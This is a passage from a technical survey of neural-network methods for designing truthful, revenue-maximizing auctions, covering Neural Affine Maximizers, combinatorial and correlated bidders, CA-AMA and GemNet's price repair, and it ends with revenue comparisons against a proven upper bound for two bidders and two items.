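TEDI cannot handle a limited supply, because separate price functions could lead two buyers to choose the same item. Ma's *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions with Neural Affine Maximizer* keeps the AMA but replaces its list. The Neural Affine Maximizer (NAM) uses a neural network to give every feasible lottery a boost.

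The auction still picks the allocation A with the highest affine welfare, but the boost λ(A) is now a function of the probabilities in A. The proofs of truthfulness and menu compatibility do not require a finite list, so they still apply.

A function can describe some auctions much more briefly than a list. For example, with three bidders and ten U[0,1] items, setting λ(A) to −0.5 times the sum of the probabilities in A gives ten separate Myerson auctions. A finite list needs over a million entries to do the same.

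A function can also offer a continuous range of lotteries, while a finite list can include only some of them. Suppose there is one item and one bidder with weight 1, and the boost for giving the bidder the item with probability a is −a²/2. The bidder can then buy any probability a for a²/2. A bidder who values the item at 0.6 does best to buy a 60% chance for 0.18.

The seller now has to search an infinite set for the winning lottery. This is easiest if λ is concave (its graph never bends upward), because any local maximum of the score is then the highest score overall. Assuming concavity loses no revenue if bidders are additive. Averaging two lotteries averages the bidders' values for them, so the seller can raise the boost of the average lottery to the average of the two boosts without changing the highest score for any bids. A concave boost function also makes each bidder's price function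 convex, as in TEDI. Ma and colleagues had suggested using TEDI's techniques to learn such boost functions as a next step.

Ma trains NAM with unbiased gradient estimates, which equal the true gradient on average. With two bidders and two items, NAM produced a truthful auction with lotteries that earned 2.4% more than the best known deterministic ones. For U[0,1] values, a 2.4% gain over the best deterministic auctions would bring revenue to about the proven upper limit of 0.892, so the comparison probably uses a different prior or a weaker baseline.

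NAM also earned more than existing methods in tests with up to 10 bidders or 30 items, using a similar amount of computation. The VVCA method cannot handle nearly as many as 30 items, because its computation triples with each added item. Ma argues that methods with finite lists tend to settle on deterministic auctions that earn less than the best lotteries. NAM's two-item result supports this, but the result for three bidders and ten items shows that list-based methods also miss good deterministic auctions.

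### Bidders who value combinations

Most of these methods assume additive bidders, but a traveller may want a flight and a hotel room together and have no use for either alone. The lotteries in AMenuNet and the lottery AMA cannot represent this case because they specify only a separate probability for each item. A bidder with a 50% chance of the flight and a 50% chance of the room might get both half the time, or always get exactly one. Both lotteries have the same expected value for an additive bidder, but the second is worthless to the traveller.

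The VVCA method avoids this problem because it assigns whole bundles and accepts a separate bid for each one. Duan and colleagues tested it on bidders who value each item at U[1,2] and value a bundle at the sum of its items plus or minus a random amount. It earned 9% more than VCG with two bidders and two items, and 5% more with three bidders and ten items. With ten bidders and five items, it earned no more than VCG. Each bidder has to report a value for every bundle, or 1,023 values for ten items.

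*Advancing Differentiable Economics* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) extends RegretNet to combinatorial auctions and allows lotteries over bundles. Its two networks, CANet and CAFormer, multiply the probability that the seller offers a bundle by the probability that a particular bidder gets it. Like RegretNet's auctions, theirs are only approximately truthful.

Pham and colleagues require that each item's probabilities add up to at most 1 and that each bidder gets at most one bundle. With three items, probabilities can meet both conditions even though no lottery can carry them out. Suppose bidder 1 gets x and y half the time, bidder 2 gets y and z half the time, and bidder 3 gets x and z half the time. Each item's probabilities add up to 1. But any two of these pairs share an item, so the seller can sell only one of them in any outcome, and the probabilities of the three sales add up to 1.5.

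*BundleFlow* (Wang et al., 2025) keeps exact truthfulness by returning to the single-bidder case. Each option on the menu is a lottery over whole bundles. BundleFlow generates each lottery by transforming a simple random distribution with a differential equation, so it never has to list all the bundles. It handles up to 500 items and earned up to 2.23 times as much revenue as earlier methods on standard test problems.

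### Outcomes other than dividing items

Affine maximizers can also choose between outcomes other than ways to divide up a set of items. In *DiffAuction* (2026), advertisers bid for space in an AI-generated image. The seller prepares a public list of layouts, each giving every advertiser a target share of the image. A learned AMA then picks one layout and charges the advertisers. The list is fixed, so training adjusts only the weights and boosts.

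Curry and co-authors extended affine maximizers to decisions over time in 2024. Suppose a computing center must decide each day whose jobs to run, and today's choice affects which machines are free tomorrow. The outcome is a plan that specifies a decision for every possible situation. If users report their values at the start, the center can pick the plan with the highest weighted, boosted sum of expected values and charge the usual payments, and the proof of truthfulness still holds. Ten situations with three possible decisions each allow 59,049 plans, but the center can attach boosts to the 30 individual decisions rather than to whole plans. Finding the best plan is then an ordinary planning problem in which each decision contributes its weighted value plus its boost. The center has to solve this problem once with all users and once without each user, and repeat these calculations whenever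 training changes the parameters.

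## Bidders whose values are correlated

Most of the tests so far assume that bidders' values are independent, but real values are often correlated. *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Value Distributions* (Huo, Zheng and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a winter clothing merchant and a beach volleyball merchant, whose values for the same advertising slot move in opposite directions as the seasons change. One merchant's bid then helps the seller estimate what the other would pay. AMAs can make only limited use of this information, because a rival's bid affects a bidder's price only through the affine formula.

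### Opposite values

Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with one item and two bidders. Bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1], and bidder 2's value is always one minus bidder 1's. If bidder 2 bids 0.3, the seller knows that bidder 1's value is 0.7. The best truthful auction offers each bidder the item for one minus the other's bid, provided that the other's bid is below 0.5. At most one bidder can accept, whatever the bids. The winner pays their full value, so the seller earns 0.75 on average, which is the average value of the item to the higher bidder.

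In an AMA without lotteries, the price moves the wrong way. Bidder 1's price for the item is

(1/w₁) [max(w₂b₂ + λ₂, λ₁, λ₀) − λ₁],

where λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ are the boosts for keeping the item and for selling it to bidder 1 or bidder 2. This price can never fall as b₂ rises. But here a higher value for bidder 1 means a lower bid from bidder 2, so bidder 1 never pays more when their value is higher. If a is the lowest value at which bidder 1 wins, bidder 1 never pays more than a, and the seller earns at most a(1 − a) from them, which cannot exceed 1/4. The same applies to bidder 2. A deterministic AMA therefore earns at most 0.5, and a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5 earns exactly that.

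Sun and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger. In their example, bidder 1's value lies between a small number ε and 1, with a distribution chosen so that no fixed price earns more than ε. The other bidders' values are a tiny multiple of one minus bidder 1's value, so their bids reveal it exactly. The optimal auction earns ε ln(1/ε)/(1 − ε), while a deterministic AMA earns little more than ε. The AMA's share of the optimal revenue can be made arbitrarily small, but it shrinks slowly as ε falls. At ε = 0.01, the AMA can still earn about a fifth of the optimum, and its share drops below 1% only when ε is below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

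### What lotteries recover

An AMA with lotteries can do better in both examples. For the opposite values, both bidders have a weight of 1 and the AMA has four allocations: selling nothing, with a boost of 0; selling to bidder 1 or to bidder 2, each with a boost of −0.75; and a lottery that gives each bidder a 50% chance, with a boost of −0.5. Ties go to the lottery. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the lottery wins with a score of 0. Bidder 1 pays 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is what the 50% chance is worth to them, and bidder 2 pays 0.2, for a total of 0.5. If one value is above 0.75, that bidder gets the item for 0.75. The lottery and the sale each happen half the time, so average revenue is 0.625.

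Here bidder 1's price for the lottery falls as bidder 2's bid rises. The auction chooses the lottery only if the bidders' shares are together worth at least 0.5, and bidder 1 pays any part of the 0.5 that bidder 2's share doesn't cover. Payments in an AMA are guaranteed not to fall as other bids rise only when there is a single item and no lotteries, though Sun and colleagues state this for AMAs in general.

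In the construction with the arbitrarily small ratio, two allocations are enough: selling nothing, and a lottery that gives bidder 1 a 99% chance and bidder 2 a 1% chance. The seller gives bidder 2 a weight so large that bidder 2's weighted value for the 1% chance equals 0.99 × (1 − bidder 1's value). With a boost of −0.99 on the lottery, bidder 1 pays 99% of their value, so the AMA earns at least 99% of the optimum. Sun and colleagues prove that every AMA with a finite list earns strictly less than the optimum here, but the seller can make the shortfall as small as they like by raising bidder 1's chance toward 100%. This relies on an exact linear relation between the values, which real bidders are unlikely to have.

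Training does not always find the lottery AMA that earns the most. On their conference poster, Sun and colleagues report results for two items, where the bidders have opposite values for each item. VCG earned 0.50, a trained lottery AMA earned 1.21, and the optimum is 1.50. Running the four-allocation auction separately for each item, which is also an AMA, would earn 1.25.

### An extra payment based on the other bids

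Sun and colleagues' remedy is the *correlation-aware AMA* (CA-AMA). It chooses the allocation like an ordinary AMA but adds a term to each bidder's payment:

pᵢ + tᵢ(b′).

Here pᵢ is the AMA payment, b′ stands for the other bidders' bids, and a neural network computes tᵢ. Bidder i cannot change tᵢ, so bidding truthfully is still optimal.

With opposite values of 0.7 and 0.3, bidder 1 wins a second-price auction for 0.3 and gains 0.4. The seller can add t₁ = 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 and collect the full 0.7. But if bidder 1's value were 0.5 and bidder 2's bid were unchanged, the total charge would still be 0.7, and bidder 1 would lose 0.2 by taking part. Individual rationality therefore limits tᵢ to the smallest AMA utility that bidder i could have, given the others' bids. Sun and colleagues consider only combinations of values that can occur when finding this minimum.

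If bidders only need to break even on average, the seller can often capture the entire surplus from the sale. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010, *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*) credit this result to Crémer and McLean, but argue that a seller should look for auctions in which no honest bidder ever loses money.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for one item and independent bidders, adding the extra payment earns the seller no more than the best deterministic AMA. In the earlier auction with a strong bidder whose value is at least 2, for example, the seller could add 2 minus the rival's bid to that bidder's payment, but a reserve price of 2 has the same effect. They conjecture a similar result for several items.

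Correlation alone is not enough for a gain either, because strict individual rationality rules out any extra payment if a bidder's values could all be zero whatever the others bid. For example, suppose that 80% of the time bidder 2's value is one minus bidder 1's, and otherwise the two values are independent. A low bid from bidder 2 then makes a high value for bidder 1 likely, but bidder 1's value could still be zero.

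### Training in two stages

CA-AMA can violate individual rationality during training, but the loss penalizes violations. The loss is negative revenue plus γ times the total amount by which honest bidders' utilities fall below zero. Training raises γ when this total exceeds a target of 0.001 and lowers γ when the total is below the target.

The first stage trains the AMA parameters and the extra payments together. It uses the usual softmax, which distorts the bidders' utilities, so the extra payments may be slightly wrong. The second stage therefore freezes the AMA, computes its payments exactly and adjusts only the network for tᵢ. With two bidders and five items, training took 27 minutes, compared with 26 for an ordinary lottery AMA. Unlike RegretNet, CA-AMA doesn't need to search for profitable false bids.

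### Letting bidders opt out

Some violations remain after training, so as a final step Sun and colleagues let a bidder opt out if their utility would be negative. The bidder then gets nothing and pays nothing, which turns a utility of u into max(u, 0). They argue that the auction stays truthful because any bid that maximizes u also maximizes max(u, 0).

The argument is correct. If an honest bid gives a bidder a utility of −0.1, every other bid gives −0.1 or less, so the bidder opts out whatever they bid. All bids then give a utility of 0, and the honest bid is as good as any other, which is all truthfulness requires.

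However, these bidders no longer have a reason to bid truthfully. In a second-price auction, anyone who bids far above their value risks winning and paying more than the item is worth to them. Here they can bid any amount without that risk, and their bids still affect what the others get and pay. Sun and colleagues warn that bidders might collude to manipulate one another's payments.

The step also needs two conditions. The first is that the seller keeps any items a bidder gives up. If other bidders could get them, a bidder might gain by changing their bid to raise a rival's extra payment and drive the rival out.

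The second is that bidders decide before the seller draws the lottery, which Sun and colleagues do not specify. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 and can buy it for 0.6, or a 50% chance of it for 0.25. Buying it outright gives more utility, 0.2 rather than 0.15. But if the bidder could refuse to pay after losing the draw, the lottery would be worth 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.25) = 0.275, and the bidder would do better to submit a lower bid that gets them the lottery.

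With the opt-out, the extra payment acts as an entry fee that depends on the other bids. For one item, this lets a CA-AMA reproduce Amir Ronen's *lookahead auction*, which picks the highest bidder, uses the other bids to update the prior for that bidder's value, and offers them the item at the most profitable price. The CA-AMA uses a second-price auction to choose the bidder and the entry fee to raise the price. Fu, Haghpanah, Hartline and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, report that the lookahead auction always earns at least half of the optimal revenue. A CA-AMA can therefore guarantee the same for one item, whereas a deterministic AMA may earn almost nothing.

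### Revenue before and after opting out

In their main tests, Sun and colleagues use a prior with negative correlation. For each item, they draw a total value uniformly from [0.5, 1] and split it at random among the bidders, using a Dirichlet distribution. A small parameter makes lopsided splits more likely. The baseline is AMenuNet, the network that generates a lottery AMA.

| Dirichlet parameter | Bidders and items | AMenuNet | CA-AMA before opt-out | CA-AMA after opt-out | Samples with negative utility |
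|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.7480 | 0.8532 | 0.8261 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 and 5 | 1.8808 | 2.3663 | 2.2694 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 3 and 10 | 3.1363 | 3.6205 | 3.5623 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 1.2123 | 1.3209 | 1.3084 | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 2 and 5 | 1.7362 | 1.9437 | 1.8934 | 2.4% |
| 2.0 | 5 and 5 | 1.0239 | 1.0406 | 1.0330 | 0.8% |

With two bidders, five items and a parameter of 0.5, CA-AMA earned 21% more than AMenuNet, even when bidders could opt out. With five bidders and a parameter of 2, the gain was only 0.9%.

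Opting out reduced revenue by 0.097 in the second row, about 20 times the average violation of 0.0048, because a bidder who opts out over a small overcharge pays nothing. The last column probably counts bidders, not auctions. If it counted auctions, each auction with a violation would lose about 2.47 on average, more than the average revenue from both bidders together.

Ronen's auction, run separately for each item, would earn about 1.98 in this setting, which is more than AMenuNet earned. CA-AMA earned 14% more than Ronen's auction after the opt-out, but with two items its lead is only 4%. Selling several items together probably helps here for the same reason as with one bidder.

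Sun and colleagues also report gains of up to 27% in tests where the values are linearly related with some probability and otherwise independent. These results are harder to interpret because the reported VCG revenues do not match the priors described. For example, when two bidders have opposite values for each of five items 80% of the time, VCG should earn 1.33, but they report 1.49.

### Two methods for a single item

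With one item, a designer can use an auction outside the affine class without searching over bundles. A single-item auction without lotteries is truthful if raising a winning bid never makes the bidder lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

Huo and colleagues build this condition into a network called Conditional Auction Net (CAN). It gives each bidder a score that rises with their own bid and never rises with anyone else's. It also computes a score for the seller keeping the item, which never rises with any bid. The item goes to the bidder with the highest score, unless the seller's score is higher. Each score is the minimum of several maximums of linear functions, so a formula gives the winner's exact price.

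The learned score for keeping the item lets a bidder's price fall when a rival bids more. If two bidders have opposite values that sum to one, their scores can be their bids, and the score for keeping the item can be one minus the lower bid. With bids of 0.7 and 0.3, bidder 1 wins and pays 0.7, its full value. In CAN, a third bidder's bid can also decide which of two others wins, even when the third bidder cannot win.

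In tests with 2 to 20 bidders, CAN earned about as much as RegretNet and more than MyersonNet, which scores each bidder using only their own bid. RegretNet is a doubtful benchmark because it is only approximately truthful. But with two bidders, CAN's allocation also closely matched the optimum that Huo and colleagues computed by linear programming.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) starts instead from Myerson's auction. Each bidder is given a *marginal profit*, which resembles a virtual value but also depends on the other bids. Selling to the bidder with the highest marginal profit gives an upper bound on the revenue of any deterministic truthful auction. This rule is usually not truthful, because raising a bid also changes the other bidders' marginal profits, so a winner who bids higher can lose.

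Guo and colleagues train a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, to imitate the rule. The network is too small to copy most of the violations. A mixed-integer program then searches all possible bids for a case where a winner loses by bidding more. If it finds none, the auction is provably truthful. Otherwise, the designer can train again with a penalty on the cases found, or restart training from a new random initialization. As a last resort, the seller can raise the winner's price to the highest bid at which the network would have them lose. The seller also raises the price further whenever this would increase expected revenue under the prior.

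Across 17 two-bidder priors, the resulting auctions earned an average of 0.26% less than the upper bound, compared with 4.2% less for a second-price auction with the best reserve price. With five bidders, the shortfalls were 0.87% and 2.4%. The method needs the full prior to compute marginal profits, whereas CAN learns from samples. Guo and colleagues presented a first version in 2024.

Guo and colleagues also tested priors built from real bids. On eBay data, their auction earned 28% more than a second-price auction with the best reserve price. But that prior came from only 13 auctions between the same two bidders, and the test bids came from it too, so the result does not show how the auction would do with new bids. On 5,711 auctions for the right to build blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, the gain was 8%.

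Guo and colleagues criticize auctions built like CAN because they cannot lower one bidder's price when another bids more. But the versions they analyzed and tested keep the item only if every score is below a fixed threshold of zero, so the criticism does not apply to CAN's learned score, and their comparisons do not show which method earns more.

Neither method sells different items together. When Sun and colleagues ran CAN separately for each of five items, with two bidders and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, it earned 1.9685. That is more than AMenuNet's 1.8808 but less than the 2.2694 that CA-AMA earned after the opt-out.

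## Separate menus made compatible after training

GemNet, the network by Wang, Jiang and Parkes, computes a separate menu for each bidder from the other bidders' bids instead of using the affine form. Its structure therefore allows two bidders to choose the same item. Wang and colleagues discourage such clashes during training, then try to remove the remaining ones by changing prices.

### Learning the menus

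Let b′ stand for the bids of everyone except bidder i. For each option k on bidder i's menu, a bundle network turns b′ into the probabilities αₖ(b′) of getting each item, and a price network turns b′ into a price βₖ(b′). The menu also includes the option of getting nothing for free. Bidder i receives the option with the highest

αₖ(b′)·bᵢ − βₖ(b′).

Bidder i's own bid is not an input to these two networks, so it determines which option the bidder gets without changing the menu. With a single bidder, b′ is empty and the menu is fixed, so GemNet is the same as RochetNet.

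The price of an option can vary along a curve as a rival's bid changes, which is impossible in an AMA. Prices vary this way in Myerson's auction for two bidders with differently shaped priors. By Hammond's theorem, every truthful auction consists of menus like these, so large enough networks with enough options can approximate the optimal auction.

Training draws bid profiles from the prior and replaces each bidder's choice with a softmax. If zᵢₖ is the share that bidder i gives to option k, and αᵢₖⱼ is the probability of item j in that option, the over-allocation of item j is

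max(0, Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖαᵢₖⱼ − 1).

The loss is minus the bidders' total payment, plus a constant λ times the total over-allocation. Suppose again that two bidders can each buy a single item for 0.8 times the other's bid. With values of 0.6 and 0.7, both buy, and their payments add up to 1.04. The auction has sold one copy too many, so with λ = 2 this profile adds 2 − 1.04 = 0.96 to the loss. If bidder 1's price were above 0.6, only bidder 2 would buy and the profile would add −0.48, so training favors prices that avoid over-allocation.

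The penalty makes over-allocation rare but does not eliminate it. The item sells at every opportunity only if bidder 1 starts buying exactly where bidder 2 stops. If two networks only approximate this boundary, both bidders will buy at some bids.

### Repairing the prices on a grid

After training, the method lays a grid over the possible bids. Each grid value of b′ determines bidder i's menu, and the method solves one optimization problem per value to adjust the prices on that menu.

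The program goes through every grid value v of bidder i's own valuation. Each v changes the menus that the other bidders face, so the method first works out what they would choose. Some of bidder i's options then fit with those choices, and others would over-allocate an item. For every v, the program must find an option k that fits and satisfies

αₖ·v − βₖ − δₖ ≥ αₗ·v − βₗ − δₗ + s

for every option l that does not fit. Here δₖ is the change in the price of option k, and s is a safety margin. The program looks for the smallest price changes that meet these conditions.

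The conditions are linear once a fitting option has been chosen to win at each v. Binary variables (0 or 1) represent these choices, so this is a *mixed-integer linear program*. It always has a solution, because the seller can raise every price until the bidder prefers to take nothing. The method adjusts bidder 1's menus at every grid value, then moves on to bidder 2, whose rival now has the adjusted menus.

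In the one-item example, suppose bidder 2 bids 0.7 and the grid has steps of 0.1. Bidder 1's price before the repair is 0.56. The table shows who buys when the margin is 0.01.

| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's price | Bidder 2 buys | Bidder 1 buys at 0.56 | Bidder 1 buys at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | yes | yes | no |
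| 0.9 | 0.72 | no | yes | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | no | yes | yes |

Both bidders want the item when bidder 1's value is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The smallest price change that fixes this raises bidder 1's price by 0.25, to 0.81. When bidder 1's value is 0.9 or higher, bidder 2 no longer buys, so bidder 1 can have the item.

On a finer grid with a smaller margin, bidder 1's new price approaches 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, the bid from bidder 1 at which bidder 2 stops buying. An AMA with weights of 0.8 and 1 would give bidder 1 that same price, and bidder 2's price would still be 0.8 times bidder 1's bid. So the repair almost turns these two menus into an AMA, though the method doesn't require this. If the method had started with bidder 2, bidder 2's prices would have risen instead.

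When real bids arrive, the networks compute each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids. The auction then adds the price changes stored for the grid point nearest to those bids. Neither step uses the bidder's own bid, so bidders cannot trigger or avoid an adjustment to their own menu.

Wang and colleagues point out that rounding every bid to the grid and discounting the prices to preserve truthfulness works with one bidder but does not extend to several.

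### From grid points to all bids

The repaired menus in the example still clash between grid points. If bidder 1's value is 0.86, bidder 1 buys at 0.81. Bidder 2's price is then 0.688, so bidder 2 buys as well. The margin has to be large enough to prevent this.

The size depends on how quickly the menus change with the bids. Suppose that when every rival bid moves by at most d, each probability on the menu changes by at most L_α·d and each price by at most L_β·d, where L_α and L_β are called *Lipschitz constants*. If grid points are ε apart, the nearest one differs from the actual bids by at most ε/2 in each value.

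For an additive bidder with m items and values between 0 and 1, moving from the grid point to the actual bids can change the utility of an option in three ways:

- The bidder's own values change, which accounts for at most mε/2.
- The probabilities change, which accounts for at most mL_αε/2.
- The network's price changes by at most L_βε/2. The stored adjustment stays the same because the nearest grid point does.

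Two options can move in opposite directions, so a comparison between them can shift by twice the total. A fitting option therefore stays ahead of the options that did not fit at the grid point if

s ≥ ε(m + mL_α + L_β).

For unit-demand bidders, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, the first m in the brackets can be 1.

A second margin covers changes in the bundles. With n bidders, the total probability of allocating an item can rise by up to nL_αε/2 between a grid point and the actual bids. The programs should therefore count a combination of options as fitting only if it leaves at least that much of each item unallocated at the grid point. If the bundles are the same for all bids, L_α and this margin are both 0.

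In the one-item example, L_α is 0 and L_β is 0.8, so a grid of tenths needs a margin of 0.18, which would raise bidder 1's price from 0.56 to 0.98. Half the margin is enough here, because the utility of getting nothing never changes, but the price is still 0.89. With a spacing of 0.01, the same calculation gives 0.879. With a coarse grid, the seller therefore turns away buyers who could have had the item.

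Wang and colleagues present a proof that a fine enough grid makes the menus compatible for all possible bids. The argument above shows that no bidder will switch to an option that clashes with what the others chose at the grid point, but it doesn't cover two bidders switching at once. Suppose each of two bidders faces a price of 0.52 when the other bids about 0.5. At the grid point where both bid 0.5, neither buys. Either could buy without a clash, since the other takes nothing, so the programs need not raise either price. If both then bid 0.54, the nearest grid point is the same, so the prices stay at 0.52 and both buy the item.

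A larger s does not help, because the margin applies only to options that do not fit. The seller also cannot require the winning option to beat all others by s. Moving one of a bidder's values to the next grid point changes the gap between any two options by at most ε, which is less than s, so the bidder's choice could never change.

A stricter test would close the gap by treating every option within s of a bidder's best as a possible choice and requiring every combination of possible choices to be feasible. In the example, the test would count both bidders as possible buyers at the grid point, so the program would have to raise one of their prices. Without this test, the guarantee is doubtful near bids where several bidders are about to change their choices. Each bidder's menu still does not depend on that bidder's own bids there, but the seller may be unable to deliver what the bidders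 choose.

### What the repair costs

With p grid levels per item, the method needs one program for each bidder and each combination of the others' bids. That makes

n·p^((n−1)m)

programs. Two bidders, two items and 100 levels require 20,000 programs, and each must consider 10,000 valuations for the bidder in question. A third bidder raises the number of programs to 300 million.

Wang and colleagues make each program much smaller. They can keep the bidder's original choice at most grid points because clashes are rare after training, and those points then need no binary variables. They also skip some of the options and use a fine grid only where the menus change quickly. For two bidders with two U[0,1] items, these steps reduce the average number of binary variables per program from 548,866 to 28, and the running time from 9,771 seconds to about 1 second.

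The number of programs still grows exponentially. With three bidders, five items and a uniform grid of ten levels, there are 30 billion programs. At one second each, they would take one processor about 950 years. The experiments cover auctions with up to eight bidders and up to ten items, so the larger auctions must use much coarser grids. Coarse grids need large margins. With five additive items and a spacing of 0.1, the formula above gives a margin of at least 0.5, even if the menus hardly change with the bids.

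### Revenue

The table shows revenue for additive bidders. In the rows marked "low", each value v has density 2 − 2v, so small values are more likely than large ones. In the other rows, values are uniform on [0,1]. A dash means there is no figure to compare. The RegretNet figures come from Jiang and colleagues, who found average regret between 0.002 and 0.004 in these settings.

| Bidders and items | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet |
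|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1.063 | – | 1.079 | 1.111 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.594 | 1.6322 | 1.6748 | – |
| 3 and 5 | 2.656 | 2.8005 | 3.1237 | – |
| 2 and 2, low | 0.514 | – | 0.558 | 0.578 |
| 3 and 2, low | 0.677 | – | 0.733 | 0.734 |

GemNet earns 2.6% more than AMenuNet with three items. The paper's text gives GemNet's revenue as 1.6546 instead of 1.6748, which would reduce the lead to 1.4%. Other AMAs can also earn more than AMenuNet, since a VVCA earned 4% more with three bidders and ten items.

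With five items, GemNet's lead is 11.5%, but this figure needs checking. A seller with ten items could split them into two groups of five and run GemNet's auction on each. With additive bidders, the combined auction would be truthful and earn 6.25. No method described so far, including those that are only approximately truthful, earned more than 5.92 with three bidders and ten items. GemNet may have found a much better auction, but clashes that a coarse grid missed could also have inflated its revenue. Counting over-allocations on a large sample of fresh bids would show which is more likely.

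Jiang and colleagues proved that no truthful, individually rational auction for three bidders and two items can earn more than 1.120, which is less than 4% above GemNet's revenue.

The clearest evidence for GemNet comes from Yao's auctions, where each value has only two possible levels and theory gives the exact optimum. The grid can then contain every possible bid, so no bids fall between grid points and the repair needs no margins. For two bidders and two items, eight programs are enough.

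Jiang and colleagues report results for seven such cases, with a low level of 3 that occurs 30% of the time. With two bidders and a high level of 4, GemNet earns 7.4774, which matches the optimal revenue to four decimals. It also matches the optimum in five other cases, and with five bidders it earns 7.9830 against an optimum of 7.9840. RegretNet earns more than the optimum for truthful auctions in six of the seven cases. According to Wang and colleagues, no other deep learning method had recovered Yao's solution when they published GemNet.

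### Who gets what

Wang and colleagues compare what the learned auctions sell to bidder 1 as bidder 1's values change while the rivals' bids stay fixed. In a setting with three bidders and three items, where values are drawn from U[0,1], they first set both rivals' values to 0.2 for every item. GemNet divides bidder 1's possible valuations into regions with the same structure as in the optimal single-bidder auction. When the rivals bid more, the boundaries between regions move but the overall structure remains.

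AMenuNet's auction, by contrast, also gives bidder 1 item 2 whenever bidder 1 values item 1 at more than 0.5 and item 3 at more than 0.2, even if bidder 1 places no value on item 2. AMenuNet's list and its training are more likely causes than the affine form, because an AMA can offer bidder 1 any finite menu for any one set of rival bids.

AMenuNet also sells bidder 1 nothing at some bids where GemNet sells them one item. Refusing a sale can be worthwhile if it allows a higher price at other bids. But an AMA has to use the same boosts for all rival bids, so a boost that withholds an item from bidder 1 at some rival bids also affects bidder 1's prices at others. GemNet can lower the price for these rival bids and leave it high for others.

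The upper-bound calculation by Jiang and colleagues provides a separate check on these shapes, because its multipliers imply which bidder should get each item without using a learned auction. For two bidders and two items with values drawn from U[0,1], with bidder 2's values set to 0.03 and 0.63, the implied boundaries are sharp and close to GemNet's. RegretNet's boundaries are blurred, and AMenuNet's allocation is very different.

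### The choice between GemNet and an AMA

GemNet's main advantage is that it can represent the best truthful auction, but training may not find it. As Jiang and colleagues note, the training problem has many local optima, so GemNet's revenue is a lower bound on the most a truthful auction can earn.

An AMA is easier to run and to trust than GemNet. The seller can stop training an AMA at any time and use it, whereas GemNet's menus can't be used until the repair is done. The seller must also store GemNet's price changes for every grid point. GemNet's options and prices are easy to read for any given set of rival bids, but they change with those bids, so one short table cannot hold them all.

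The AMA's advantage grows with the size of the auction, since some AMA methods handle 30 bidders or 30 items and none needs a repair. GemNet is best suited to small auctions, where a fine grid is computationally feasible, and to auctions where bidders' values can take only a few levels.

### Later work on separate menus

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) uses menus of this kind to sell advertising in the output of language models. Each advertiser has its own network, which takes the other advertisers' values and returns a price for every option on the menu. Each update samples the advertiser's own value 3,000 times and smooths the choice with a softmax. The networks usually converge quickly and then keep oscillating, but the final results depend little on the training settings.

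Bidders who value combinations of items remain the hardest case. Wang et al., who designed the one-bidder method BundleFlow, suggest learning a separate BundleFlow menu for each bidder and then repairing the prices as in GemNet. They identify the grid as the main obstacle. With five items, a bidder can report a separate value for each of 31 bundles, so even two grid levels per value give over 2 billion possible valuations per bidder.

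## How much revenue the affine restriction costs

GemNet can earn more than a trained AMA because it can represent any truthful auction and an AMA cannot. A method can also earn more because training did not find the best AMA, or because the method lets bidders gain by lying. These causes are easiest to separate for two additive bidders and two items with U[0,1] values, the setting in which researchers have tested most methods. There, the affine restriction costs the seller at most 2.4% of the best truthful revenue, and possibly nothing.

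### Revenue with two bidders and two items

The table compares each auction's revenue with 0.892, the upper bound that Jiang and colleagues proved for truthful auctions.

| Auction | Type | Revenue | Compared with 0.892 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | AMA | 0.667 | −25.3% | Jehiel and colleagues, 2007 |
| Separate Myerson auctions | AMA | 0.833 | −6.6% | Myerson's formula, 1981 |
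| Pair only, with best reserve | AMA | 0.839 | −5.9% | Tang and Sandholm, 2012 |
| Deterministic AMA from earlier searches | AMA | 0.862 | −3.4% | Curry and colleagues, 2023 |
| AMenuNet | AMA | 0.863 | −3.3% | Wang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Lottery AMA | AMA | 0.868 | −2.7% | Curry and colleagues, 2023 |
| Mixed bundling with reserve prices | AMA | 0.871 | −2.4% | Tang and Sandholm, 2012 |
| GemNet | any truthful auction | 0.876 | −1.8% | Jiang and colleagues, 2026 |
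| RegretNet | approximately truthful | 0.878 | −1.6% | Dütting and colleagues, 2021 |
| RegretNet | approximately truthful | 0.908 | +1.8% | Jiang and colleagues, 2026 |

The GemNet paper gives two other figures for GemNet's revenue, 0.878 in a table and 0.8979 in the text. The second cannot be right for a truthful auction, because it is above the upper bound. The 0.876 figure is the most recent and comes from the same three researchers. Differences of one or two thousandths may be sampling error.

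The cost of the affine restriction is the difference between the best truthful revenue and the best AMA revenue. The best truthful revenue is at most 0.892, and the best AMA earns at least 0.871, so the cost is at most 0.021. It could be zero, because nobody has shown that the best AMA earns less than the best truthful auction in this setting. GemNet earns only 0.6% more than the mixed bundling auction, and that margin would shrink if some of GemNet's menus are incompatible between grid points.

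The best AMA probably earns slightly more than 0.871. A deterministic AMA that treats the bidders alike and the items alike has three boosts that can be set independently: one for selling a single item, one for giving both items to the same bidder and one for splitting them. The mixed bundling auction sets all three with only two numbers, the reserve price and the bundle boost. A search that Tang and Sandholm restarted from this auction reached 0.872. Lotteries or unequal weights might add more.

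### How the upper bound works

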